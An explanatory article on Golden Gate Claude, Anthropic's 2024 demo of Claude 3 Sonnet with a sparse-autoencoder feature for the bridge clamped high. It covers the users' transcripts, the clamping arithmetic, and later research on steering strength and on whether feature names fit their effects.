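# Golden Gate Claude: what happens when one concept in a language model is artificially amplified

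## What Golden Gate Claude was and what it did

Golden Gate Claude was an altered version of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model from the AI company Anthropic. A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Anthropic researchers had found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, and they held that pattern at an artificially high level. The public could talk to the altered model for 24 hours in May 2024. People asked it about pets, recipes and break-ups, and its answers kept returning to the bridge.

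The demo was a by-product of a research paper. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), published on 21 May 2024, described how the researchers had identified millions of concepts in the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial products. The bridge was one of four simple examples at the start of the results, along with brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. The researchers also found concepts more relevant to AI safety, such as deception, scam emails and errors in computer code, and Anthropic presented the work as a step towards safer models.

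Two days later the company put the altered model on its website, where users could reach it through a small picture of the bridge. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), warned that the model's behaviour might be unexpected or even jarring, and a line under each reply advised users not to expect "reasonable" responses. The software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog that the model disappeared about 24 hours after its release (*Golden Gate Claude*, 2024). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the demo "half a joke", though one that illustrated the method (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

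### What Anthropic changed inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how likely every possible next token is given the tokens so far, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer of the model reads and adds to in turn. In the first layers, the list holds little more than the token's identity. By the middle layers, it also holds much of what the model has computed from the surrounding text. Templeton and colleagues looked there because they expected to find abstract concepts.

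People can't interpret the numbers individually because each concept involves many of the model's neurons (its smallest computing units) and each neuron takes part in many concepts, as Anthropic explained in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, its plain-language summary of the paper. The paper rests on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions, which are particular combinations of numbers rising and falling together. Similarly, north-east is a direction on a map even though the map has no north-east axis. A direction that corresponds to a recognisable concept is called a feature, and the feature is active on a token to the extent that the token's list of numbers points in that direction. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly independent directions than it has dimensions, so a model could store millions of concepts in much shorter lists.

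To find these directions, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that rebuilds the model's activity from a few entries in a very large dictionary of directions. Using only a few entries favours directions that recur across many texts, and people tend to find those meaningful. The largest of the three dictionaries had about 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token. The rebuilt activity accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the original, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Roughly 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

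An SAE's directions come without names, so people name them by looking at the texts that activate them. The researchers named entry 31,164,353 "Golden Gate Bridge" because nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge. It also responded to the opening of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Nearby features in the dictionary included ones for Alcatraz, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's *Vertigo*.

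The feature also activated more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes from an SAE researcher, gives this more weight than the paper does. By Anthropic's own scoring, the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge, and the name fits only the top tenth of activations or less, judged by eye from the graph. This is a fair criticism of the label, but it matters less for the demo, where Anthropic pushed the feature far above the range in which the label is in doubt.

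Once researchers have found a feature, they can use activation steering to change the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its prompt or its weights (the numbers fixed by training). Anthropic used a blunt form of steering called clamping, which holds one feature at a constant value on every token, whatever the text is about. In the paper's bridge example, that value was ten times the highest the researchers had observed. A clamped model asked about pretzels therefore processes every word of the question and answer with the bridge feature held at that value. Anthropic stressed that it had used neither a hidden instruction nor extra training.

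Steering was older than the demo. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose comments appear in Mowshowitz's *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024), attributed much of the excitement to people who had never come across the idea. He was fairly sure he had not seen anyone steer such a large model before, but called this "a difference in degree not kind".

### What users got

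Anthropic's announcement gave three examples of the model's behavior. When asked how to spend $10, it would recommend driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it would write about a car that could not wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably say the Golden Gate Bridge.

When Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate", citing a striking orange colour and beautiful suspension cables. That name was usable, but when he asked for a chocolate-covered pretzel recipe, the result was one that nobody could make pretzels from. The ingredients began with a box of "Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks" and included a gallon of seawater, along with flour, sugar and chocolate chips. The numbered steps told the cook to lay out a length of the bridge, cross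 it by hot air balloon or helicopter, and wipe away the fog before pouring the chocolate.

A reading group's event page, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, relays three longer exchanges that users had posted, in which some answers were again disrupted more than others. One answer, on breaking up with a girlfriend, is still recognisable as advice, although it tells the user to remind her how much the bridge means to them both and then explain that the fog has rolled in. Another, on the rules of rugby, is nonsense. It awards points for pylons and suspension cables, bans sailing under the bridge, and makes the field 1.7 miles long, which is the length of the bridge.

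In the remaining exchange, a user asked for a cake recipe along with the model's thought process, and the reply keeps breaking off to correct itself. The model first describes visualising the bridge, then writes that there is no cake there and that it will put the bridge out of mind. A few steps later, it combines the wet and dry ingredients "by driving over the bridge". An oven at 325F and some icing appear only near the end.

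Golden Gate Claude brought up the bridge even when told not to. Janelle Shane's AI Weirdness post *get working on your april fools eiffel tower* reproduces a screenshot in which a user asks for pancake instructions that don't mention bridges. Claude agrees, then recommends the view from the Golden Gate Bridge before getting started. Shane missed the demo and says she cannot verify the examples people posted.

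On 24 May, the GitHub user riceissa (2024) posted a full conversation, *golden gate claude, round 1*, in which the user challenged the model to give ten replies without mentioning the bridge or San Francisco. The model accepted the rules and lost every round. In one reply it wrote that it could not reveal its location because that would involve the iconic bridge, then offered the orange colour and the churning fog as hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco. Of its 15 replies in the transcript, 14 name or all but name the bridge or the city, and the other mentions low fog and marine winds in the bay area. The user had raised the subject in about half of the turns, so this count overstates how often the bridge came up unprompted. But the model also mentioned the bridge when asked "who are you?" and "where are you located".

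One user in Mowshowitz's round-up complained that the setting broke the model too much, because it misread questions as well as drifting towards its topic, and wished for a slider to adjust the strength. The pretzel and rugby examples support this complaint.

### Mentioning, valuing and identifying

Readers of these conversations may conclude that the model kept mentioning the bridge, that it loved the bridge, and that it thought it was the bridge. These are separate claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others, but they are easy to run together. Within two sentences, Anthropic went from quoting the model's statement "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" to describing the model as "effectively obsessed" with the bridge.

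Golden Gate Claude's mentions of the bridge are the best-documented part of its behavior. Many of its conversations show intrusion, the appearance of a concept in an answer to which it is irrelevant. Readers can recognize intrusion without a theory of what goes on inside the model. It is a sign of high salience, meaning that a concept comes up readily without anyone asking for it.

Nobody seems to have measured how often Golden Gate Claude mentioned the bridge by running a fixed list of questions through the demo during its 24 hours. Anthropic wrote of "most queries" in the announcement and "almost any query" in the summary, but gave no figure for either. The paper shows selected outputs, and users shared replies that made them laugh, rarely ones that left out the bridge.

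At the time, Stephen Casper, a researcher who had published predictions about the paper before it appeared, complained of "lots of cherry-picked examples". Mowshowitz relays one author's assurance that the examples were not cherry-picked, and cites the 3,000 randomly chosen features that Anthropic put online. Those features are good evidence on whether SAE features in general have clear meanings, but they don't show how often a clamped feature appears in the model's answers. A low rate would still be surprising. Anyone could ask the demo any question for a day, and people would have complained if it had mostly behaved normally, but the complaint on record is that the clamp was too strong.

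It is much less clear whether the model valued the bridge. Valuing something means, at a minimum, giving up other things for it, and preference strength measures how much a model gives up for a target when it has to choose. The $10 answer is weak evidence of such a choice, because the money was imaginary, the question named no alternatives, and a toll is the obvious link between a small sum of money and a bridge. The love story is also weak evidence, because it describes the car's love, not the model's.

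The model's direct statements conflict on whether it was fixated on the bridge. In riceissa's transcript, it writes that it is "particularly fascinated" by the bridge, then one question later denies having any obsession or fixation. It also writes that it will never tire of admiring the bridge's beauty. In the cake recipe, the bridge is an obstacle. Templeton and colleagues report that steering can modify a model's "preferences, stated goals, and biases", but their example for the bridge feature is a statement about identity and involves no choice. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Amodei mentioned "obsessive interests" to explain why the demo came across as more human than other versions of Claude, so he was describing an impression. Neither Anthropic nor the users behind these transcripts tested whether the model would give something up for the bridge.

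The main evidence that the model identified with the bridge is a single pair of answers. When asked "what is your physical form?", the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet replied that it had none because it was an AI model. With the feature clamped, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and that its physical form was the bridge itself. Mowshowitz took this answer at face value and wrote that the model thinks it is the physical bridge. The example in Anthropic's announcement is weaker evidence because the user asks the model to imagine what it looks like, so its answer is less clearly a claim to be the bridge.

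In the one long transcript, by contrast, the model did not claim to be the bridge, although the bridge filled much of the conversation. riceissa twice asked the model who it was, and both times it said it was Claude, an artificial intelligence from Anthropic without a physical form, while also mentioning the bridge or San Francisco landmarks. The wording of the question may explain some of the difference, since asking about "physical form" prompts a description of an object, while "who are you?" prompts a name. The settings may also have differed. In the paper, the feature was clamped at ten times its observed maximum, but Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the public version.

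## How clamping a feature puts the bridge into every answer

Clamping is a short calculation that the researchers' software repeats at every token. It uses both halves of the SAE. The encoder measures how active each feature is, and the decoder turns those measurements back into a residual stream.

### What the SAE computes

The encoder takes the residual stream at one token, written as a vector x, and computes an activation for every feature i:

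fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Training sets the weights eᵢ and the offset bᵢ. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activation:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and c is a second offset. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

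loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second penalizes feature activity, which favours rebuilding each token's vector from few features. Templeton and colleagues set λ, which scales the penalty, to 5. They included ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match. They count fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ as the feature's activation, which is equivalent to giving every direction a length of 1.

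The weights eᵢ determine which texts activate a feature, and people name the feature based on those texts. The direction dᵢ determines what the feature adds to the stream. A clamp overrides the encoder's measurement and uses only the direction, so predicting a clamp's effect from the feature's name means inferring what the feature does from what activates it.

Anthropic trained its SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream is smaller than the activity inside the layers, so working with it takes less compute. It also holds the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, so a concept spread over several layers can still appear as a single direction. The clamp applies at the same halfway point, so layers in the first half process a question about pretzels exactly as usual, and only the second half receives the altered stream.

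The bridge feature came from the largest of the three dictionaries, which had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 entries. About 2% of the entries in the smallest and 35% in the middle one were never active in the researchers' sample. The largest had a higher share of inactive entries but still had the most active ones, roughly 12 million. Bigger dictionaries made finer distinctions. For example, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. As a rule of thumb, a dictionary with N active entries was more likely than not to contain a concept if the concept's name made up at least one in every N tokens. Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

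### How Anthropic identified the bridge feature

The researchers gave the model the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and looked at which features were most active on the last word. Feature 31,164,353 ranked first, followed by a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for words in phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

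The same feature came first for a photograph of the bridge, after the researchers had discarded features that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, which removed those that respond to images of any kind. In the Wikipedia test in six other languages, it had the highest average activation of any feature on every sentence.

These checks establish that the feature activates on text about the bridge. To find out whether it also activates on other text, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (the bridge is irrelevant to the whole passage) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations were all rated highly consistent with the description, and the scores fell as activation weakened. The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. They had no equally rigorous way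 to measure how often the feature fails to activate on text about the bridge, and they offer the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check.

### The clamp, step by step

The appendix to the paper describes the intervention, which works as follows:

1. Run the model as usual up to the middle layer and take the residual stream x at one token.
2. Pass x through the SAE to get the rebuilt vector x̂, and compute the error, x − x̂, which is the part of x that the SAE failed to capture.
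3. Replace the bridge feature's activation with a chosen value v, leave every other feature's activation alone, and decode again.
4. Add the error back.
5. Run the remaining layers on the result.

Anthropic clamped the bridge feature at every token of every input. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) applied the same procedure to Google's Gemma 2 model and wrote it out as equations. Their clamping included even the special token that marks the beginning of a text.

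Put together, the steps simplify a good deal. The rebuilt vector and the error add up to the original x, and the only change is to one term in the decoder's sum. If f is the bridge feature's normal activation and d is its direction, the later layers receive:

x′ = x + (v − f) d

The clamp therefore moves the stream along a single direction, by the amount the feature falls short of v. The rest of the stream stays the same, including the part that the SAE cannot reproduce. If the researchers had passed on the rebuilt vector without the error, the model would have lost that part on every token, and the effects of the bridge would have been hard to distinguish from those of a poor reconstruction.

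Researchers can also set v below zero, which moves the stream in the opposite direction, although the encoder never produces a negative activation. When Anthropic clamped a feature for code errors to minus five times its maximum, the model ignored a misspelt variable and predicted the output the correct program would have given.

### Clamping compared with adding

A common alternative is to add a fixed amount of the direction at every token. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, use this form, in which the stream becomes x + a d and the amount a is the same everywhere. The two operations differ only on tokens where the feature is already active. Suppose that the bridge feature is at 0 on one token, in a recipe, and at 4 on another, in a mention of the bridge:

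| Token | Normal activation | After clamping to 8 | After adding 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a recipe | 0 | 8 (the clamp adds 8) | 8 |
| In a mention of the bridge | 4 | 8 (the clamp adds 4) | 12 |

Adding keeps the gap of 4 between the two tokens, while clamping removes it. After a clamp, later layers can no longer use this feature to distinguish a token about the bridge from a token about dough. They can still use other features, such as the one for the word "bridge", because the clamp doesn't change them.

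At Anthropic's setting, the difference between clamping and adding is proportionally small. If the highest activation the researchers had observed were 4, a clamp at ten times the maximum would bring both tokens to 40, while adding 40 would bring them to 40 and 44. Experiments that add a direction are therefore a reasonable guide to what a strong clamp does. Both methods act in every context, unlike some other forms of steering, which switch on only in certain contexts.

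### Why the result is intrusion

When a model clamped at the paper's setting processes the word "pretzel", its later layers still receive the information about pretzels, along with a bridge signal ten times as strong as the strongest one the researchers had found in real text. This much follows from the formula alone.

In ordinary use, a high value on this feature accompanies text about the bridge, so training would have shaped the model's later layers to continue such text appropriately. They probably respond to a clamped value in much the same way. Templeton and colleagues published answers from the clamped model that fit this explanation, but they did not trace what the later layers computed in the bridge example.

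The researchers' best direct evidence involves a different feature. They showed the model a function that multiplies two numbers and asked for its output on 1 and 2. The model normally answered 2. When they clamped a feature for addition to five times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs, although the multiplication sign was still in the prompt. This is a single example, but if the clamp had only made words like "sum" more likely, the arithmetic could have stayed correct. Instead, the model processed the code as if it were addition. A similar effect would explain the complaint that Golden Gate Claude misread questions.

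The new subject comes from the direction in which the model's activations are pushed, since a large push alone does not supply one. To test whether any large disturbance would throw a model off topic, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed the residual stream of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, a long way in random directions. The model's answers changed and became more repetitive, but of 40 answers to a request for a tomato soup recipe, 31 still mentioned tomato or olive oil and kept the structure of a recipe.

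Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also measured how often an amplified feature intrudes. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, they amplified one feature associated with answers about AI capabilities. Words from its usual vocabulary, such as "consciousness" and "intelligence", then appeared in 50% to 80% of answers about tomato soup, car engines and flat tyres. Without steering, they appeared in about 1% of answers to such practical questions. About 83% of the steered answers had no repeated phrases and a normal variety of words, so the intrusion did not occur only in broken text. The experiment used a smaller model and a different feature, and it added a direction instead of clamping the feature, but it measured the behaviour that Golden Gate Claude's users described.

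The model's own words probably made the intrusion worse. A language model takes the text it has written so far as input, and the first half of the model, which the clamp doesn't affect, processes that text normally. Once "Golden Gate Bridge" is in the answer, those words produce their own activity for the bridge, including on the features for landmarks and for the word "bridge" that the clamp didn't change. The later layers then receive the artificial signal together with much of the pattern that usually accompanies it, which should make another mention more likely.

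This feedback is inferred from how language models work. It can't explain the first mention, which must come from the clamp. For example, the model named the pet pelican "Golden Gate" in answer to a question that didn't mention a bridge. Researchers could measure how much the feedback contributes by deleting each mention before the model continues and seeing how much later the next one appears. No one seems to have published such a test on Golden Gate Claude.

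The clamp may also explain why the answers contained so much of San Francisco besides the bridge, though this too is an inference. Directions for related concepts lie close together in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, close to the bridge feature, and features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further out. Two directions that are not at right angles overlap. If the overlap between the bridge and one of its neighbours were 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, moving the stream 40 units towards the bridge would also move it 12 units along the neighbour's direction. This effect would be slight at ordinary strength but considerable at ten times the maximum.

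### Why the value has to be so high

Templeton and colleagues found that they typically had to clamp features outside their observed range to get interesting results. For the bridge feature, that means going beyond the level a mention of the bridge produces, even though such a mention clearly affects the model's output. They mostly worked between minus ten and ten times a feature's maximum, because values around a hundred times the maximum typically made the model produce nonsense.

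They suspect that this is because the clamped feature has to make up for related features that the clamp doesn't raise. In ordinary text, related features rise together. The word "Bridge" in "Golden Gate Bridge", for example, activated at least five features with related meanings, and a clamp raises just one of them.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results on Qwen allow a partial test of this idea. They chose three features that the model uses when it discusses minds and existence, and counted how many of its answers about soup, engines and tyres contained philosophical vocabulary. None of 45 answers did when they applied a moderate push to one feature, but 32 of 36 did when they applied the same push to all three.

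Some of that gap is due to size, since three pushes together move the stream almost twice as far as one. But when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen doubled the push on the single feature to make the distances similar, the vocabulary appeared in only 25 of 45 answers (56%), compared with 89% for the three features together. Moving several related features was therefore more effective than moving one of them about as far, as Anthropic's explanation would predict. The comparison covers only vocabulary, because the answers at both settings had become very repetitive. It also can't show that shared activity is the only reason Claude needed such high values.

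### Whether "Golden Gate Bridge" is the right name

The feature's weak activations mostly have little to do with the bridge. This is a serious objection to the feature's name for anyone who wants to use it as a detector, because weak activations are the most common kind, and a weak activation on a random piece of text would be poor evidence that the model was processing anything about the bridge.

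Templeton and colleagues acknowledge the pattern and list several possible causes. The activation level might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or a feature might respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE might have separated the concepts imperfectly, or overlapping directions might interfere with one another. The feature's name might also be slightly wrong, with the mistake showing mainly at low activation levels.

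They reply that very weak activations probably mean little. In their experience, rounding these activations down to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. They add that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, so the feature's name should fit those above all.

The decoder's formula partly supports this reply. A feature contributes its activation multiplied by a fixed direction, so an activation ten times as large moves the stream ten times as far, though how much the answer changes is less certain. In the same paper, the researchers removed features one at a time while the model worked out the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most. Across two such examples, the correlation between a feature's activation and the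 effect of removing it was 0.12. These figures show that high activity is an unreliable sign of influence, but they don't refute the reply, because they compare different features rather than strong and weak activations of the same feature.

The demo set the feature to ten times its maximum in Anthropic's data, so no collection of example texts, whether they activated the feature strongly or weakly, could show what would happen at that level. The feature's name was therefore a prediction about a range nobody had observed, and researchers had to steer the model to test it.

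### How well a name predicts an effect

The bridge's name passed that test, but other names fail it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined a Qwen feature whose strongest examples were statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", which suggested the name "AI self-disclaimer". Amplifying the feature made disclaimers less common, the opposite of what the name implies. The share of the model's answers to questions about its identity that contained one fell from 87.5% to 34.4%, and the model wrote about being deep in contemplation instead. Most of those answers were repetitive. When they pushed a similarly named Gemma feature in the negative direction, disclaimers became less common, as expected, but the model also referred to itself as "we" in every answer. Most of that text remained fluent.

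Many features don't work by promoting particular words. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared the directions of features in three models with the weights that turn the final residual stream into scores for the next token. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the features pointed towards a coherent group of tokens, such as "frozen", "freezing" and "refrigeration", though the exact share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose. Other features influenced attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. Removal tests confirmed both roles. In 88% to 100% of cases, switching off a feature that pointed towards a group of tokens changed the score of its main token more than switching off a comparison feature did.

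In the Gemma models, features that promote particular tokens were rarest in the middle layers, where involvement in attention was highest. The bridge feature comes from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. If Claude is organised similarly, the feature may act more by changing what later layers attend to in the text than by directly raising the score of the word "bridge". This is a guess, because Liu and Deng did not study Claude.

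The effect of a feature also varies with the text around it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from the smallest Gemma 2 model in many different contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Of the features that helped the model recall which country a city is in, 7,715 in one type of SAE were active in enough contexts to analyse. Only 5 of these changed the scores in the same direction every time, by a fairly strict standard. About 14% showed a more complicated regularity, and the rest had no clear pattern or only a diffuse one. Hoang and colleagues explain that removing a feature always changes the middle of the model along the same line, but the later layers transform that change differently in each context.

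The words that the clamp favoured in Golden Gate Claude also varied with the context, but they all concerned the bridge. The same push led to a toll in an answer about money, orange colouring in an answer about a pelican, and suspension cables in an answer about rugby. A reader can therefore predict the topic of an answer from a feature's name without being able to predict its words. The removal experiments also make much smaller changes than clamping a feature at ten times its maximum, and such a strong push may override some of the variation.

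Steering by a feature's name works better when people choose the name carefully. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features of a Gemma 2 model with the subject tags, such as "baseball", that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange attach to their posts. They steered with the 50 best matches for each forum, and another language model rated the answers for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. On several forums, the scores came close to those of LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of additional weights. A random sample of 100 features with ready-made names from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, did worse.

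One step in the selection checked whether a feature affected the model's output. Skipping it made only a modest difference, so names based only on what activates a feature were good guides to what the feature does. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen, since a correlation doesn't guarantee a causal effect. But they had selected the clearest matches and set the strength separately for each one. They describe even successful steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

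Even when a feature's name is accurate, its numerical score can be a poor guide to what steering it will do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares scores used to select features with the effects of steering them. One type of score is a statistical coefficient. For features selected this way, the typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect. Depending on the setting, 21% to 50% of the coefficients had the wrong sign, so a feature predicted to make an answer more likely made it less likely. Another score, which estimates a feature's contribution to the answer, had the right sign in at least 379 of 380 cases.

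Unwanted effects are harder to forecast. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports an attempt to use simple statistics about a feature to predict two kinds of side effect before any steering: inconsistency between contexts and changes to other features. Screening features this way made steering cleaner on new texts, but which kind of side effect this reduced varied between models.

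The bridge feature is a favourable case, because it is one of four introductory examples that Anthropic chose for being easy to interpret. The success of its name is therefore weak evidence that names fit the millions of other features in the dictionary. The name also succeeded only in part, because anyone who knew it could have predicted that the clamped model would talk about the bridge, but not that it would describe the bridge as its own body.

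## How the strength of the clamp changes the answers

Researchers can set a feature to any value, and several groups have raised the value in steps and recorded what the model wrote. Most of them found three ranges. At low strength, the answers look ordinary. Past a threshold, the concept intrudes into the answers, but a reader can still follow them. At somewhat higher strength, the model repeats itself or writes nonsense. The middle range is usually narrow, and its position depends on the feature, the model and the question.

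### An Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge

The most detailed record of the three ranges comes from a 2025 open reproduction of the demo. Outsiders can't alter Claude 3 Sonnet's internals, so the experimenter used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta that anyone can download, and amplified the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge. Public SAEs for this model included one clear Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15, near the middle of its 32 layers. That feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77.

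A few trials by hand showed that no single strength suited every question. With the feature's direction added at strength 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and at strength 11 it answered with repetitive gibberish. When the experimenter asked for ideas for starting a business, strength 8 had no obvious effect, apart perhaps from a hint of French food and culture, while strength 11 produced a clear mention of the tower. Above 20, almost every answer was gibberish.

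The experimenter then tried a series of strengths on 50 ordinary requests. A second language model, GPT-OSS, gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction, and being fluent. At low strength, the concept score was zero and the other two were close to 2, as for the unaltered model. As the push approached half the typical size of the residual stream at that layer, the concept score began to climb and the other two dropped abruptly. At higher strengths, all three scores collapsed. The concept score fell because answers such as "E E E E E" don't mention the Eiffel Tower.

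To choose the best strength, the experimenter combined the three scores using the harmonic mean, which is zero whenever any one of them is zero. With a plain average, the unaltered model would have come out best, because it earns nearly full marks for two qualities and nothing for the third. By the harmonic mean, the best push was about half the typical size of the stream, or about twice the feature's highest recorded activation.

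At that setting, the experimenter ran 400 test prompts with answers of up to 512 tokens. The average scores were 1.03 for including the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, and the combined score was 0.44. The unaltered model, when instructed to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer, had a combined score of 1.67.

An average harmonic mean of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the answers scored zero on at least one of the three measures. Each measure is scored 0, 1 or 2, so an answer's harmonic mean is zero if any of its scores is zero, and at least 1 otherwise. The three separate averages don't show this, because gibberish that mentions the tower and fluent answers that don't mention it still raise some of them.

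*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar split, with answers tending to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. Weak pushes had hardly any effect, and strong ones caused nonsense or repetition. At intermediate strengths, the model could sometimes still resist the push. The threshold varied so much between features that the researchers had to estimate it separately for each one.

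The Eiffel Tower experiment also compared clamping with adding. At the same nominal strength, the clamp increased the concept score without harming the other two scores. This is puzzling because at these strengths a clamp can't move the stream further than adding does. The experimenter suggested that the clamp might prevent excessive activations or counteract other features that suppress the tower, but tested neither idea. *AxBench* (2025), a comparison of steering methods, had found adding more effective on Google's Gemma models. It tried clamps from 0.4 to 100 times a feature's maximum.

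Some of the damage came from how the program picked words. Making the choice less random and mildly penalizing words already in the answer reduced repetition and improved fluency and instruction following, and the tower appeared as often as before. The strength at which a steered model becomes unreadable therefore depends partly on settings unrelated to the feature.

### Why small increases matter so much

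The way a language model computes probabilities can explain why the middle range is narrow. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by x multiplies its odds by eˣ, where e is about 2.718, so equal steps in the logit multiply the odds by equal factors.

The following example is an idealised illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that, in an answer about something else, the word "bridge" has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each token, and that the answer is 200 tokens long. Suppose also that steering raises the word's logit by the same amount at every token:

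| Rise in logit | Probability at each token | Chance of at least one mention | Expected mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,350 | 14% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1 in 500 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 in 184 | 66% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1 in 68 | 95% | 2.9 |
| 8 | 1 in 4.4 | almost 100% | 46 |

When the logit for "bridge" rises by 2, the word becomes seven times as likely, but six readers in seven would see nothing unusual. At a rise of 5, nearly every answer mentions the bridge about three times, which is roughly how Golden Gate Claude behaved when it was more readable. At 8, almost every fourth token is "bridge", which makes coherent sentences impossible. If the logit rises in proportion to the strength of the push, a fourfold increase in strength is enough to turn a barely visible effect into a ruined answer.

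The same arithmetic may explain why two questions can need different clamp strengths. If a question makes the word ten times as likely to begin with (1 in 1,000), a rise of 2 gives a 77% chance of a mention, compared with 14% in the table. This could be why the business question needed a stronger push than "Who are you?", although no one measured the starting probabilities in that experiment.

A real clamp changes many words' logits by amounts that vary with the context, and the tokens of an answer aren't independent. Earlier mentions make later ones more likely, which would probably make the real curve steeper than the one in the table.

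Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, developed this idea into a theory and tested it. They treat a model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as a particular persona, and they express that belief as log odds (the logarithm of the odds). Steering adds a constant to the log odds, and so do examples of the behaviour in the prompt:

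log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and b is the model's initial inclination. The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the model's behaviour. Converting log odds into a probability gives an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

Bigelow and colleagues used the same Llama model as the Eiffel Tower reproduction and asked it whether it would make statements typical of, for example, a psychopathic or narcissistic person. They varied the steering strength and included up to 128 example answers in the prompt. Across five sets of questions, the formula's predictions for steering strengths not used to fit it had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

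Because the two influences add up, a small increase in either can change the model's behaviour when it is already near the threshold. This would fit the feedback in Golden Gate Claude's answers if each mention of the bridge works like another example in the prompt. The experiments did not test that assumption, because their examples were complete questions and answers and the model replied with a single yes or no.

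The theory holds only over a limited range. For the psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas, Bigelow and colleagues saw the S-curve at strengths between −3 and 3 on their scale. With much stronger steering, behaviour no longer followed the formula. The theory therefore describes the change from the first range to the second, but not the collapse that follows. In some other models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

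### Why stronger steering ends in nonsense

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau studied the collapse in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). They looked at directions built by averaging the model's activity over texts that show a concept and subtracting the average over texts that don't. For a simplified language model, they proved how the probabilities of words change as the push along such a direction grows.

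As the clamp gets stronger, the total probability of the target concept rises along an S-curve, much as in Bigelow and colleagues' theory. Most individual words, however, become more likely, peak, and then become less likely. Words unrelated to the concept peak first and start to fade while the concept's own words are still becoming more likely. Then most of the concept's words fade too. Only the few words most strongly associated with the direction keep rising, and they eventually take over the answer.

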